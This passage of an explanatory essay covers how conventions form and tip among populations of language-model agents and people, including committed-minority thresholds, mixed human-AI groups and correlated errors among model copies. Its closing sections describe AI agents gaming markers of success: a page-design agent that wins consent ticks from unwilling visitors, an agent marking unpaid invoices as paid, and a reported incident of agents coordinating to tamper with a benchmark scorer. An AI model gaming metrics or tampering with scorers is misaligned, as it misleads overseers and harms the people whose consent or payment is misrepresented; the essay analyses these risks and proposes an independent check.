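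Conventions also depend on who interacts with whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using the same recorded responses. When each agent could interact only with four fixed neighbours, agreement sometimes took 12 times as long. The network rarely changed which convention won, but in GPT populations of 10,000, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could interact, while "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four neighbours. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any two could interact, but always did with four neighbours each.

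### How many determined agents does it take?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention among people. They paid ten groups of 20 participants to agree on a linguistic norm, then brought in confederates who promoted a different one (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). Groups abandoned the old norm once confederates made up about 25% of their members.

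| Population | Committed share needed to overturn a convention |
|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues' human groups | about 25% |
| Ashery and colleagues' four models | 2% to 67% |
| Two of Bin Tareaf's models | 20% |
| Five more of Bin Tareaf's models | 30% or 40% |

In two further models, Bin Tareaf found that even 40% committed agents were not enough to change the convention. In one run that he followed in detail, six committed agents among 24 faced an established convention, and everyone had switched after 162 interactions, or about 13 for each agent. He chose this run as an illustration, and it used a model already known to tip at 20%.

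The range is wide partly because the threshold depends on which convention is in place. The letters that a model's groups tend to adopt anyway are much harder to dislodge than the others. The threshold also depends on how long the experimenters wait. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found that with simple rule-following agents, the committed minority wins in many settings if it has enough time. So 25% shouldn't be treated as a fixed threshold, for people or for machines. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, warn that somebody could exploit this sensitivity to manipulate a population of AI agents.

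### People and AI agents together

Most conventions that involve AI agents will also involve people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs, and found that all but the mixed pairs could form conventions.

Larger groups can do it too, depending on their mix of people and AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired participants at random for 40 rounds and asked them all to describe the same abstract shape. After each round, the two partners saw each other's descriptions. The last column shows how similar the group's final descriptions were.

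| Share of AI agents | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group to agree, because they tended to adapt to the people. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. At three quarters the group agreed again, but this time the people had adapted to the agents. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups used "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Measuring only how strongly each group agreed would show little difference between the two.

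When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in its final vocabulary. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents starting with similar wording and changing it less than people did. When a weaker model made up the same share of the group, agreement recovered to 0.73, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as general thresholds.

### Are nine copies nine witnesses?

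Nine Aston residents who keep independent records leave an observer with 0.0046 bits of uncertainty about the town's money. If nine copies of a model are each right nine times in ten but all make the same mistakes, they leave the observer with 0.469 bits, the same as a single resident would.

Real copies aren't quite this bad, since they answer with some randomness, and using different models helps a little. With the error correlation of 0.54 that Arbel and Hoffman found between models reading contracts, the standard formula for averages makes nine answers worth

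$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.54} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones.

If the copies run the bakeries rather than report on them, what they accept becomes part of the practice, and one bakery is excellent evidence about the other eight. Redundancy improves, but the latent grows to include every quirk of the model, much as the latent for a single street included the noisy dog. An observer who knew only the town's custom would still find the bakeries correlated, so the custom alone would no longer mediate between them.

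The experiments measured how similar the agents were. Ezaki's agents nearly all avoided the same road, Bin Tareaf's picked the same name before they had any history, and Chen's began with similar descriptions. None tested whether an observer could recover a human community's practice from a mixture of people and copies. The claim that copies would be poor evidence of that practice is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

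### Records that describe last year's practice

A model learns from text that people wrote before its training ended. If it writes a town's invoices, minutes and guidebooks, those documents may describe how the town used to work.

Suppose Aston switched from shells to beads last month. An observer collects nine records, three written by people and six by AI assistants. The people are right nine times in ten, but the assistants still write "shells" nine times in ten. A typical sample has six records for shells and three for beads. If the observer treats them as records from nine independent residents, she will put the odds on shells at $9^3$, or 729 to 1. A larger sample with the same mixture would make her more confident in the same wrong answer.

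The closest measurement comes from a bargaining game in Bin Tareaf's study. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and normally neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing paid 40 points, so any lower offer was worth refusing. One model, Qwen3-32B, began to refuse offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It seems to have reproduced the human habit instead of calculating a threshold from the new payoffs. Only one of the 12 models set the right threshold.

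That is very different from a town's invoices, and the naming games suggest the opposite, since agents there gave up an established convention when their recent partners did. An assistant that can see this week's sales might keep up with a changing practice. The claim that AI-written records would lag behind a practice is therefore an inference, and the size of any lag probably depends on whether the assistant sees current evidence or relies on its training.

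Stale records could also affect the practice if people act on them. In the banknote example, suppose acceptance has collapsed to 10% but the records still show 90%. Traders would have to give the records more than three quarters of the weight for the note to recover. A false report of collapse needed only one quarter of the weight to bring the note down, because the tipping point of 70% is much closer to 90% than to 10%.

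### Producing the signature without the consent

A ticked box is evidence of consent only because of how people usually come to tick it. Suppose half of a website's visitors want a service, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given visitor wants it. If 95% of visitors who want it and 5% of those who don't tick the box, seeing whether a visitor ticked it reduces that uncertainty to 0.29 bits. Suppose the owner then lets an AI agent design the page and rewards it for ticks. The agent tries thousands of layouts and keeps one that gets ticks from 98% of willing visitors and 90% of unwilling ones. Seeing whether a visitor ticked the box now leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty.

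The agent has found that it is easier to get people to tick a consent box than to make them willing. It hasn't forged any ticks, and it may understand consent very well.

Similarly, an agent told to reduce the number of unpaid invoices can chase the debtors or mark the invoices as paid. Marking them makes the seller's ledger look as if the debtors had paid, but it adds no money to the seller's bank account. An agent that controlled the bank's own records would be more dangerous, because under banking rules an entry there usually makes a payment rather than just reporting one.

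These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above involved consent or payment. But AI agents have interfered with other markers of success. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation into a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated projects to tamper with the scorer of the benchmark they were working on. The score was supposed to show how well the agents had done the task, just as the tick was supposed to show what the visitor wanted.

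The obvious precaution is to keep at least one observable that the agent can't influence. For example, somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the answer can telephone a random sample of visitors and ask whether they wanted the service. Their answers will show how reliably the ticks indicate consent, as long as the agent isn't the one answering the phone.
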